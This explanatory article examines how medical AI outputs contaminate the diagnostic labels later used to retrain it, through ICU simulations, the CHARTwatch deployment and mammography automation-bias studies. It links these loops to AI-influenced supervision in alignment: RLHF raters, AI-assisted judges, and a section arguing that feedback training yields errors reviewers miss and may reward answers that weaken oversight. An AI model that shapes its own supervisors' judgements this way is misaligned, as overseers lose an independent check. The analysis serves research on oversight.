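# Clinical Label Feedback Loops as a Case Study of AI-Influenced Supervision

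## How a diagnosis becomes training data, and why alignment researchers should care

A clinical label feedback loop occurs when a medical AI system's output affects the diagnoses or outcomes that hospitals record, and those records are then used to train the same system or its successor. Medical AI learns mostly from examples, such as an X-ray paired with a diagnosis, or blood results paired with what later happened to the patient. When clinicians made their diagnoses unaided, the many errors in the records were their own. Clinicians now often see an AI's suggestion before they record a diagnosis, so a mistake in the suggestion can enter the record, and the next model can be trained on it as if it were correct.

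Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, face a version of the same problem. They train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and those people increasingly use AI to help them judge. Medicine is a good place to study the problem because a hospital can sometimes find out who was right by taking a biopsy or waiting.

### From the scanner to the next model

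Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a fever and a cough. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and the hospital's network sends the image to the radiologists' archive and to an AI system for detecting pneumonia. The system marks a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The radiologist opens the image with the mark already on it, agrees or disagrees, and signs a report, which goes into the patient's electronic record. Months later, a developer collects a few hundred thousand such images, extracts "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" from each report, and trains the next version of the system.

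Some designs deliberately shorten this path. *Integrating AI into Radiology workflow* (2019) describes a "feedback" stage in which radiologists add, edit or remove the AI's annotations in an image viewer, and the hospital periodically sends the results to a server that retrains the model. This is attractive because these models need a lot of annotated data, which radiologists produce all day in their normal work. But an annotation that the radiologist leaves unchanged enters the training set whether or not she examined it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the wider change in clinical work as a shift from making decisions to reviewing AI output.

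The word "pneumonia" attached to the image is its label, the answer the model learns from. A label is contaminated if it would have been different had nobody seen or acted on an AI's output. Contamination is usually impossible to observe in a single case, because the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI's mark on it, and nobody knows what she would have written without it.

### What stands behind a label

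Checking whether a label is right requires something better to compare it with. In *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this the reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition or how far it has advanced. They prefer this term to the more common "ground truth" because no standard is absolute in practice. A condition may have several reference standards, ranging from expensive, accurate methods to cheap ones that every hospital can manage.

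Some reference standards are events, such as a patient's death or a surgical complication. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give the example of an American surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Its developers could check every prediction against what happened to the patient. The paper contrasts this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, for which the standard was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. This careful procedure gives every image one agreed answer, but that answer is still a recorded opinion.

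Many medical labels depend on human judgement. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, cite pneumonia as a poorly defined outcome that experts assign variably, which leaves a model no ground truth to learn. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes most data in electronic health records as "downstream" of human judgements. Even a label that looks like a hard fact may record a decision. Drukker and colleagues point out that if a developer trains a model to predict admission to intensive care, the label records whom the hospital chose to admit, and any bias in those choices passes to the model.

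This matters for feedback loops because events and opinions become unreliable as standards in different ways. If the standard is a panel of experts who have begun to follow the AI, it shifts with the AI it is supposed to measure. The developer then needs an independent check, meaning a source of correction that the AI has not influenced. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray without the AI's mark would serve, and so might a later scan, provided that the AI's suggestion had not already altered the treatment.

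### Four routes from an AI's output to a label

An AI's output can affect a label through the clinician's judgement, the treatment, the choice of whom to test, and the meaning of the disease category.

The shortest of these runs through the clinician, who copies the AI's answer or leans towards it. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow writes "pneumonia" because the system has flagged it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Anchoring, the pull of a first piece of information on a later judgement, can affect even a clinician who does check. The AI can also influence clinicians without showing them an explicit answer. Drukker and colleagues imagine a developer who shows experts two regions of a lung image and asks which looks more diseased, with software that always puts the region with the higher AI score on the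 right. The experts see no scores, but they are likely to notice the pattern and may begin to favour the right-hand side. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) raises a related concern that clinicians who label data with the help of suggestions may settle for a substandard suggested label when a search would have turned up a better one.

Many medical writers mean this route by "feedback loop". In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, quoted in O'Hanlon's *The Self-Fulfilling Algorithm* (2026), Hasanzadeh and colleagues defined "feedback loop bias" as the bias that arises when clinicians habitually accept an AI's wrong recommendations, so that the mistakes enter the data as labels and later rounds of training strengthen them. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the loop in much the same way. The definition requires both habitual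 acceptance and retraining. A model can mislead clinicians for years without learning from the resulting errors if its developer never retrains on their records, and if clinicians reject most of the model's errors, the few they accept will have little effect on the next model. When both conditions hold, the model's error rate can grow from one update to the next. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) were among the first to study this effect, called error amplification.

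Less obviously, an AI's prediction can change how doctors treat a patient, and so change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and a model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. He doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like him, and the model retrained on their deaths predicts a 0% chance of survival. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the record shows an alarm with no collapse after it.

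The records in these examples are accurate. The transplant patient did die, but his label is still contaminated if ECMO would have saved him, and comparing the model's predictions with the record will not reveal this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A cancer centre stops giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model correctly predicts that they will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped. They now die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours. The model still separates the two groups well, so the deployment is a success by the usual measure of accuracy.

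If an AI's risk score determines which patients get a test, the patients with low scores go untested, and a case of sepsis among them may never be recorded as sepsis in the data. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, trace such missed cases to a common labeling convention. If *y* is whether the patient has the disease, *t* is whether anyone tested for it, and *ỹ* is the label in the training set, then with a perfect test *ỹ* = *y* when *t* = 1. When *t* = 0, developers often set *ỹ* = 0, which labels untested patients as healthy whether or not they have the disease. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might be valid only for the small fraction of patients who get tested.

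A hypothetical example shows how recording untested patients as healthy can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the disease. The AI flags 100 patients, including 35 of the 50 who are sick, and doctors test only those it flags. The tests find the 35 cases, and the other 15 are recorded as healthy. According to the data, the AI caught every case, but it actually caught 70%. The tests reveal its false alarms but not its misses, because the patients it missed were never tested. Laboratory results can therefore be a poor independent check on an AI that determines who gets tested, even if it has no influence on the results themselves.

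Chang and colleagues were mainly concerned with clinicians who test some groups of patients less than others. Black patients, for example, are screened for colon cancer at lower rates. A model trained on such data can underestimate the risk in the undertested group, and clinicians who act on its estimates will continue to test that group too little. Chang and colleagues also prove that if two groups have the same mix of patient characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in both, unequal testing alone does not make the model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other.

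Finally, the meaning of a disease category can shift. For example, doctors who have seen many AI-flagged X-rays may start to count fainter shadows as pneumonia. The underlying mechanism is older than AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape the understanding of a disease, which in turn shapes who receives the diagnosis next.

A clinician who copies an AI's output or leans on it when making a diagnosis is the closest match to AI-influenced supervision, which is feedback, grading or labelling of an AI by people or models whose judgement an AI has already shaped. In both settings the label is a judgement, and the AI affects it by influencing whoever makes that judgement. The other routes act on the patient, the sample or the vocabulary, and they correspond less closely to what happens in language model training.

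### The same difficulty in alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method of training language models on human judgement. It begins with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*). They fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts the person's choice; in the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, over many rounds of trial answers, towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each training label therefore records one person's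 opinion of which answer is better. If raters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the procedure will train the model to give confident wrong answers.

Three further terms recur in the alignment literature. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is reinforcement learning from human feedback with an AI, rather than people, supplying the preferences. Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will surpass the supervisor. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people judge the work of an AI more capable than they are. One such method is debate, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as AI agents reducing a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

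Hospitals may start using something very like RLHF themselves. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating a clinician's override of an AI recommendation as a preference, training a reward model on the overrides, and presenting the highest-scoring action as the main recommendation. Under this proposal, the reward model would get no correction when a clinician did not override a bad recommendation.

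The worry for alignment is that AI can influence the judgements developers use to train it. As a model's work grows longer and harder to check, the people judging it turn to AI for help, perhaps to the same model or a closely related one. Their judgements then agree with the model more often, partly because the model influenced them. Agreement is useful evidence only if the judge might disagree when the model is wrong, so this influence makes it less useful.

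Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, an unaided judge is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the judge simply records the model's answer.

| Adoption rate | Judge agrees with model | Labels that are correct | Model's mistakes that the labels correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
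| 50% | 93% | 92.5% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Agreement and label accuracy both rise down the table, so in one sense AI help has improved the supervision. But the errors that remain in the bottom row are the model's own, and a successor trained on those labels has no data that would correct them. If the model were worse than its judges, the labels would get worse too. The assumption that judge and model make unrelated mistakes is also optimistic. They may have correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict, and then even the unaided judge corrects less than the top row suggests.

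Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take the argument furthest in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which examines the plan to have AI agents do alignment research. Setting aside the possibility of sabotage, they argue that training on human feedback makes work look correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to share mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less vigilant, so preference training could reward whatever makes oversight ineffective. It recommends keeping such training only where someone audits users' approval against separate measures of oversight quality.

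How much of AI training this affects depends on the task. A proof or a piece of code can often be tested in a way that doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the judge's opinion hardly matters. Bowkis and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they include assessing whether an advanced AI is safe. Other sciences have corrected bad judgement through trial and error. In this case, they argue, the error that reveals an over-optimistic assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

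## An intensive-care risk model retrained on its own mistakes, and a hospital system that measured the effect

Label feedback loops can affect even a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, although death is one of the most reliable labels in medicine and doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. A patient may die because doctors acted on the model's prediction, like the transplant patient whom the hospital refused ECMO. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when a hospital keeps retraining a model on such deaths.

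### The simulation

The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adam and colleagues kept only stays of at least 48 hours. That left about 31,000 stays, of which roughly 10% ended in death. The model predicted death from 47 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory results.

Everything rests on one assumption about care. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctor believes it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies. A missed death has no such effect, because that patient would have died whatever the doctors did. So only false alarms can change a label, and they can change it only from "survived" to "died". Each round of the simulation then goes like this:

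1. A batch of new patients arrives, with their true outcomes.
2. The model predicts death or survival for each of them.
3. Where the model predicts death for a patient who really survived, the software changes the label to "died" with a probability equal to the adoption rate. All other labels stay as they were.
4. The model trains on the altered batch, with or without the older data.
5. The researchers reset the threshold, meaning the score above which the model raises an alarm, so that the false positive rate on the original and the altered data together comes out at a chosen value, such as 20%.

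After each round of retraining, the study scored the model on a separate set of patients with unaltered labels. A real hospital has no such set once its doctors start following the model.

Resetting the threshold after every update is meant to keep false alarms at the rate the hospital has agreed to tolerate, 20% of survivors. But the developer has to measure that rate on recorded survivors, and the model's own mistakes have removed some patients from that group.

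### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with full treatment. The model has 80% sensitivity, so it raises alarms for 80 of them. Its false positive rate is 20%, so it also raises alarms for 180 of the 900 who would survive. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 80 out of 260, or 31%.

If the doctors act on every alarm, the 180 patients with false alarms die too, and the hospital records 280 deaths. A death then follows each of the 260 alarms. If the doctors act on half of the false alarms, 90 of those 180 patients die.

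| | No adoption | 50% adoption | Full adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded deaths | 100 | 190 | 280 |
| Precision according to the record | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Sensitivity according to the record | 80% | 89% | 93% |
| False positive rate according to the record | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| True precision | 31% | 31% | 31% |

The developer now lowers the threshold to get back to a 20% false-alarm rate. Under full adoption, the record contains 720 survivors, none of whom set off an alarm, so she lowers it until 144 of them would. Those 144 are in addition to the 180 earlier false alarms, which she now counts as deaths. In the next batch of similar patients, the model will therefore raise false alarms for 324 of the 900 who would survive, a true rate of 36%.

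A formula describes the process if the developer uses only the newest batch and the model goes on ranking patients in the same order. Let *r* be the target false positive rate, *a* the adoption rate, and *f* the true false positive rate before an update. The true rate after the update is

*f*′ = *r* + *a*(1 − *r*)*f*.

With a 20% target and full adoption, the true false-alarm rate climbs from 20% to 36%, 49% and 59%, and continues towards 100%. With 50% adoption, it rises to 28%, then 31%, and levels off at 33%. Halving adoption reduces the eventual increase by much more than half because, when doctors reject the model's predictions, some false alarms stay in the record where the developer can count them.

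A developer who watches only the AUC will see nothing wrong, because AUC depends on the order in which the model ranks patients. In the example, that order stays the same while the cut-off moves. Adam and colleagues found this pattern in their data with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. They trained it on 10% of the patients, updated it on 70% and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its AUC stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising. They conclude that AUC is a misleading way to compare models in use, since a hospital always uses a model at a particular cut-off.

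The problem does show up in AUC with random forests, which combine many decision trees. When Adam and colleagues updated a random forest every year on clean labels, it did much better than one they trained on the first two years of data and then left unchanged. When they let false alarms corrupt the labels, the updated model did worse than the unchanged one.

Adam and colleagues call their scenario a worst case, and a hospital would notice if its deaths nearly tripled. Smaller effects would be much harder to detect. With a 2% false positive rate and 50% adoption, there would be 9 additional deaths among the same 1,000 patients, which a hospital could easily attribute to a bad winter.

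Adam and colleagues propose a statistical test that detects the loop by checking for an apparent improvement in the model. If the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted jumps after deployment, as it does from 80% to 93% in the example, the model may be creating the labels that confirm its predictions. They tried the test on a model that started with a 20% false positive rate. When the model had been trained on only 100 patients, the test needed 30 new patients to detect the loop, and by then the false positive rate had risen to 46%. With 1,000 training patients, it needed 20 new patients, and the rate was still 19%. The test's weakness is that it would also flag a model that had really become better at identifying dying patients.

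### What speeds the loop up and what slows it down

The rise in the false positive rate depended heavily on how the model was updated. The rate rose fastest when Adam and colleagues adjusted the model slightly to fit each new batch of data and ignored everything older. It rose least when they kept the original training data, which predate the model and so contain none of its mistakes. Refitting the model from scratch on the past year's data alone was among the worst choices for limiting feedback, even though earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it because a model refitted on recent data adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

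Adam and colleagues found that the feedback loop slowed considerably when doctors followed the model less often. They compared full adoption with constant adoption rates between 50% and 90%, and the model's false positive rate rose less at lower adoption rates. They also varied the doctors' own false positive rate from 1% to 20%, but this had little effect compared with the model's false positive rate.

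They also simulated doctors who lose trust in a failing model, by setting the adoption rate to one minus the model's latest false positive rate. This worked for XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, but failed for random forests. The simulated doctors judged the model by its false positive rate on the old, clean training data. The random forest's threshold had risen so far that the model gave few false alarms on those data, so the doctors trusted it more as it got worse on new patients. Real doctors would be even worse off, because they would have no clean data to judge the model by.

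The damage can be temporary. On a simple artificial dataset, the model got worse and then recovered, because clean labels kept arriving alongside corrupted ones and the task needed few examples. Recovery is harder on intensive-care data.

The team went on to study the causes in more detail. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the recorded label an exact definition. Let *y* be the true label, *g*(*x*) the model's prediction for a patient with data *x*, and *z* a random variable that equals 1 with probability *p*. The recorded label *ŷ* is then

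- 1 if *y* = 1;
- 1 if *y* = 0, *g*(*x*) = 1 and *z* = 1;
- 0 otherwise.

The value of *p* is lower when doctors ignore the alarm or follow it without changing what happens to the patient. Adam and colleagues set *p* to 1 in most of their experiments, which amounts to letting the model decide on its own.

At each update, the developer fits a new model to labels *ŷ* that the current model has already influenced. Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this cycle in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which covers any prediction that can influence the outcome it is meant to predict. They asked, among other things, when repeated retraining settles down. In a setting like this one, a model that has settled can still be wrong. For example, if a model predicted death for everyone in a unit where doctors always acted on its predictions, every patient would get palliative care and die, the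 records would match the predictions, and retraining would change nothing.

The 2022 experiments used neural networks with up to four hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. With clean labels and enough data, the four-layer network beat logistic regression. With corrupted labels and an initial false positive rate of 20%, it eventually did worse than logistic regression, because its extra layers let it learn the model-made mistakes as well as the real pattern. At an initial rate of 10%, network size made no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, substantially reduced the deterioration.

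A developer's initial choice of threshold also affects how the model performs after later updates. Many developers pick the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. On MIMIC-IV this gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues found that a threshold with a 9% rate lowered F1 slightly at the start but gave a better model in later years. They recommend simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold that performs best on average across them.

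One of their comparisons bears on human oversight. The first model had a 20% false positive rate, but a simulated human corrector kept half of its false alarms from becoming labels. The second had a higher alarm threshold, which gave it a 10% rate, and all of its false alarms became labels. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. The corrector removed mistakes at random, including ones the model made with high confidence, whereas the higher threshold removed only borderline cases. This is encouraging only if real doctors also correct mistakes at random. If they catch the borderline alarms and defer to the confident ones, they will help little more than a higher threshold would.

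Hospitals often test a model before deployment in a silent trial, where the model runs on live patients but nobody on the ward sees its predictions. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they don't change any labels. This makes the trial a fair test of how well the model predicts, but it also means the trial can't reveal error amplification. A model that passes can still begin to contaminate its own data as soon as staff can see its predictions.

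### When the alarm works

In these simulations, doctors give up on the patients the model flags. On most wards, staff instead try to prevent the predicted event, as with the patient whose blood pressure was about to collapse. If they succeed, a correct alarm can look like a mistake. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more a model and its accompanying treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

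In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, if treatment now saves half of the 80 whom the model correctly flagged, recorded deaths fall from 100 to 60. The model's precision appears to fall from 31% to 15%, and its sensitivity from 80% to 67%, even though it flagged the same people and the resulting treatment saved 40 of them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect with a published model based on health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC dropped significantly, while its real predictive performance stayed the same.

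The harm comes when a developer interprets the drop as decay and retrains the model. The new model learns that patients with these test results usually survive, so it gives them lower risk scores. The ward then gets no alarm, and the next such patients miss the treatment that saved the earlier ones. Adam and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of error amplification because the corruption comes from correct predictions rather than errors. They expect it to need different remedies.

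Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect of successful intervention using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess and at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, when the researchers held its sensitivity at 90%. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly doesn't flag, so the retrained model raised more false alarms. Because treatment had saved some of the patients who looked sickest, how ill patients looked on arrival became a weaker predictor of death in the retraining data. The retrained model therefore had to flag more people to keep catching 90% of deaths.

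In another of Vaid's scenarios, a hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury, and developers then used that hospital's records to build a new model that predicts death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, although nobody had acted on its predictions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains the mechanism using sepsis as an example: a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which distorts the data for anyone who later wants to predict death. In a third scenario, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

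So a developer can't rule out contamination by checking that her own model is new. She needs to know which other models were in use when the hospital collected the data, and which patients they affected. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how and when predictions influence decisions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) notes that most of the proposed remedies depend on this information.

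### CHARTwatch

One hospital, St. Michael's in Toronto, has tried to estimate the effect for a system it uses. It introduced CHARTwatch in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, a paper on its deployment, the program runs every hour on each patient's demographic details, laboratory results and vital signs. When it puts a patient in the high-risk group, it pages the physicians and the charge nurse on their hospital phones. Charge nurses also get an email about their ward's patients twice a day.

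The hospital then had to decide whether to retrain the model on data from patients whom CHARTwatch had already affected. Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied this question in a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They first surveyed clinicians in real time and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to find out how often an alert prevented a patient's deterioration, which they call the effective intervention rate. They then used the results to set up retraining experiments with a range of these rates.

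In the survey, clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on an alert when they agreed with it. Alerts that the team already expected probably changed little, and those it rejected may have changed little too, which is consistent with the low effective intervention rate. The retraining experiments used rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the lowest best represented CHARTwatch.

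At realistic settings, one retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, which is reassuring for a hospital that plans to retrain only once. Colacci and colleagues add that the effect accumulates, so a hospital that retrained five times could lose up to 10% if the losses added up. A small change in AUC is also weak evidence of how many false alarms the retrained model would raise at a given threshold. In the earlier logistic regression experiments, AUC stayed flat while false alarms multiplied, although the simulated alarms caused events and CHARTwatch's alerts prevent them.

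The study's central result is the 10% figure, which comes from real clinicians and patients. The researchers did the retraining only on their computers, and nobody used a retrained CHARTwatch on the wards to see whether it got worse. Even the 10% figure depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the alert. A chart shows that a nurse called a doctor and that the patient recovered, but a reviewer has to decide whether the call led to the recovery.

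### Throwing away the suspect data

If a model's alarms contaminate labels, the obvious remedy is to leave the affected patients out of the next training set. Adam and colleagues tried three versions of this in 2020. The most drastic drops every patient for whom the model raised an alarm. A milder one estimates how many recorded deaths exceed the usual rate and drops that many at random. The third drops the same number but chooses patients whose scores were just above the alarm threshold, on the assumption that the model's least confident alarms are the most likely to be wrong.

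Dropping every patient who triggered an alarm worked best, coming closest to an ideal method that removes exactly the false labels, which is possible only in a simulation. But in the worked example with full adoption, it would discard 260 patients, including 80 of the 100 who were going to die. Of the 740 who remain, only the 20 whom the model missed die. The developer is left with a death rate of 2.7% instead of 10%, and no new examples of the deaths that the model is good at finding. Adam and colleagues also found that dropping these patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so some of the method's success may be peculiar to this dataset.

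Random dropping did nearly as well, which is surprising given what it leaves in the data. It removes 180 of the 280 recorded deaths, leaving 100 among 820 patients, a rate of 12%. But about 64 of those 100 "deaths" would still be patients whom treatment would have saved. The method also requires an estimate of the correct death rate. In an epidemic, it would discard real deaths because they raised the rate above that estimate.

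Dropping the least confident alarms did worse than dropping alarms at random. The 2022 paper tested more sophisticated ways of finding the false labels, such as retraining the model without one patient at a time to see whether it improves. On credit risk data, none of these methods beat chance at finding labels the model had corrupted. Ordinary errors are scattered and stand out against the pattern in the rest of the data, but errors made by a model agree with it, so a method that uses the model to look for them will tend to miss them. Adam and colleagues had more success with a correction that doesn't try to identify individual patients. It adjusts the model's predicted probabilities for the known false positive rate during training, and it requires almost no computation.

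Colacci and colleagues faced the opposite distortion, so they instead removed the patients who had triggered a CHARTwatch alert and had *not* deteriorated, since the alert might have saved them. They conclude that this may reduce the contamination. But a false alarm also produces an alert with no deterioration. In the version of the example where treatment saves 40 people, this rule removes those 40 and also the 180 who were never in danger. Every alert left in the data was followed by a death, so the developer has discarded all the evidence that the model raises too many alerts.

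Choosing which patients to drop therefore requires knowing how doctors respond to an alarm. The suspect labels are those of patients who died after an alarm if doctors withdraw treatment, and those of patients who survived after one if doctors intervene. On a ward where doctors do both, only the drastic rule covers every suspect label.

Retraining less often is another option and takes no extra work to implement, but Adam and colleagues found that it helps only under some conditions. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds to them, frequent small updates do no more damage than rare large ones. If the developer trains on a sliding window that discards older data, frequent updates are significantly worse, because the window soon contains nothing from before the model was deployed. Never retraining avoids the loop, but the model becomes outdated. During the first wave of COVID-19, according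 to ACP Internist, the mix of patients changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts.

All of these remedies try to remove the effect of the doctors' response. Lenert and colleagues would instead include it in the model, by modelling the outcome and the treatment together. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one such approach, prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Such a model can distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one whom fluids and hydrocortisone rescued. It needs either data from randomised trials or observational data and the strong assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption is hard to defend in intensive care, where doctors decide partly on what they see at the bedside.

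### Accurate and harmful

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a harmful model will pass for a success even if nobody retrains it. To put numbers on their example of the cancer centre and its radiotherapy, say that 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones all used to get radiotherapy, and that 600 and 400 of them lived for six months. A model that predicts survival from growth rate then has an AUC of 0.60. The centre withdraws treatment from the fast-growing group, and only 200 of them live that long. The AUC rises to 0.71. Another 200 people have died early, and the model has become more accurate.

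The AUC provably stays the same or rises whenever a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms neither group. A rise means that the patients who lost the treatment are doing worse if the hospital used to treat everyone, or that the patients who gained it are doing better if it used to treat no one. The proof covers a simple setting in which a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients and doctors previously treated them all alike. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

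The change does show up in calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the centre now observes 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it has not changed treatment in ways that affect outcomes. A useful model will therefore lose its calibration too, so the loss is not by itself evidence of harm. Poorly calibrated models are usually refitted. Here the refitted model would predict 20%, which would remove the mismatch and make withholding radiotherapy look better justified than before.

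Doctors had this problem before they had machine learning. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines the prognosis of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If tests suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and the family may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies whether or not the tests were right, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors do discover a mistaken *good* prognosis, because treatment continues and the patient fails to recover.

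Their argument also implies a limit of silent trials beyond the one Adam and colleagues identified. Suppose that researchers test a new prognostic model and hide its output from the doctors, who still use the older tests. One of these has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. When an older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and the doctors withdraw life support, the researchers record a death, and if the new model correctly predicted recovery, they mark it wrong. The new model can inherit the older test's mistakes without influencing anyone. The researchers could avoid this by continuing treatment to see who recovers, but that would keep some patients alive in a state that they and their families wanted to avoid, and Mertens and colleagues regard this ethical objection as very strong.

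### Evidence from working hospitals

No patient's care changed in the studies by Adam, Vaid or van Amsterdam. Adam and colleagues altered labels in software, Vaid and colleagues simulated the interventions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues proved theorems and ran numerical experiments. The simulations show that the loop follows from plausible assumptions. Its strength in practice depends on the adoption rate and on how often an alert changes the outcome, both of which the simulations take as inputs. CHARTwatch provides a low real-world estimate of how often an alert changes the outcome, for one system in one hospital.

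Deployed models sometimes get worse. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that about two-thirds of the studies of sepsis models in use did not report the models' accuracy after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. A decline could come from a feedback loop, a change in the patients, a model that never suited the hospital, or treatment that worked, and accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

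Some evidence from a system in use comes from outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Nikhil Malik found that Zestimate, the property website Zillow's model for estimating house prices, amplified pricing errors, particularly when it had overestimated a price. This is easier to study in house sales because economists can compare many similar homes. To show the same thing in intensive care, a hospital would have to retrain a live model on its own records and compare it with one trained on patients whose doctors had never seen an alarm, which none of these medical studies did.

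## Mammogram readers who see the AI's answer first

In mammography, researchers can measure how often clinicians go along with an AI's mistakes, a rate they had to assume in the intensive-care simulations. A radiologist can read the same breast X-ray with and without the AI's marks, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows which reading was right. In such experiments, wrong suggestions have misled even very experienced readers. Yet in the largest trial in routine screening, radiologists found more cancers with AI support than without it. These results are compatible because labels can become more accurate overall even if radiologists correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

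### Planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

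| Readers | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would see almost no difference between beginners and radiologists with an average of more than 15 years of practice. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

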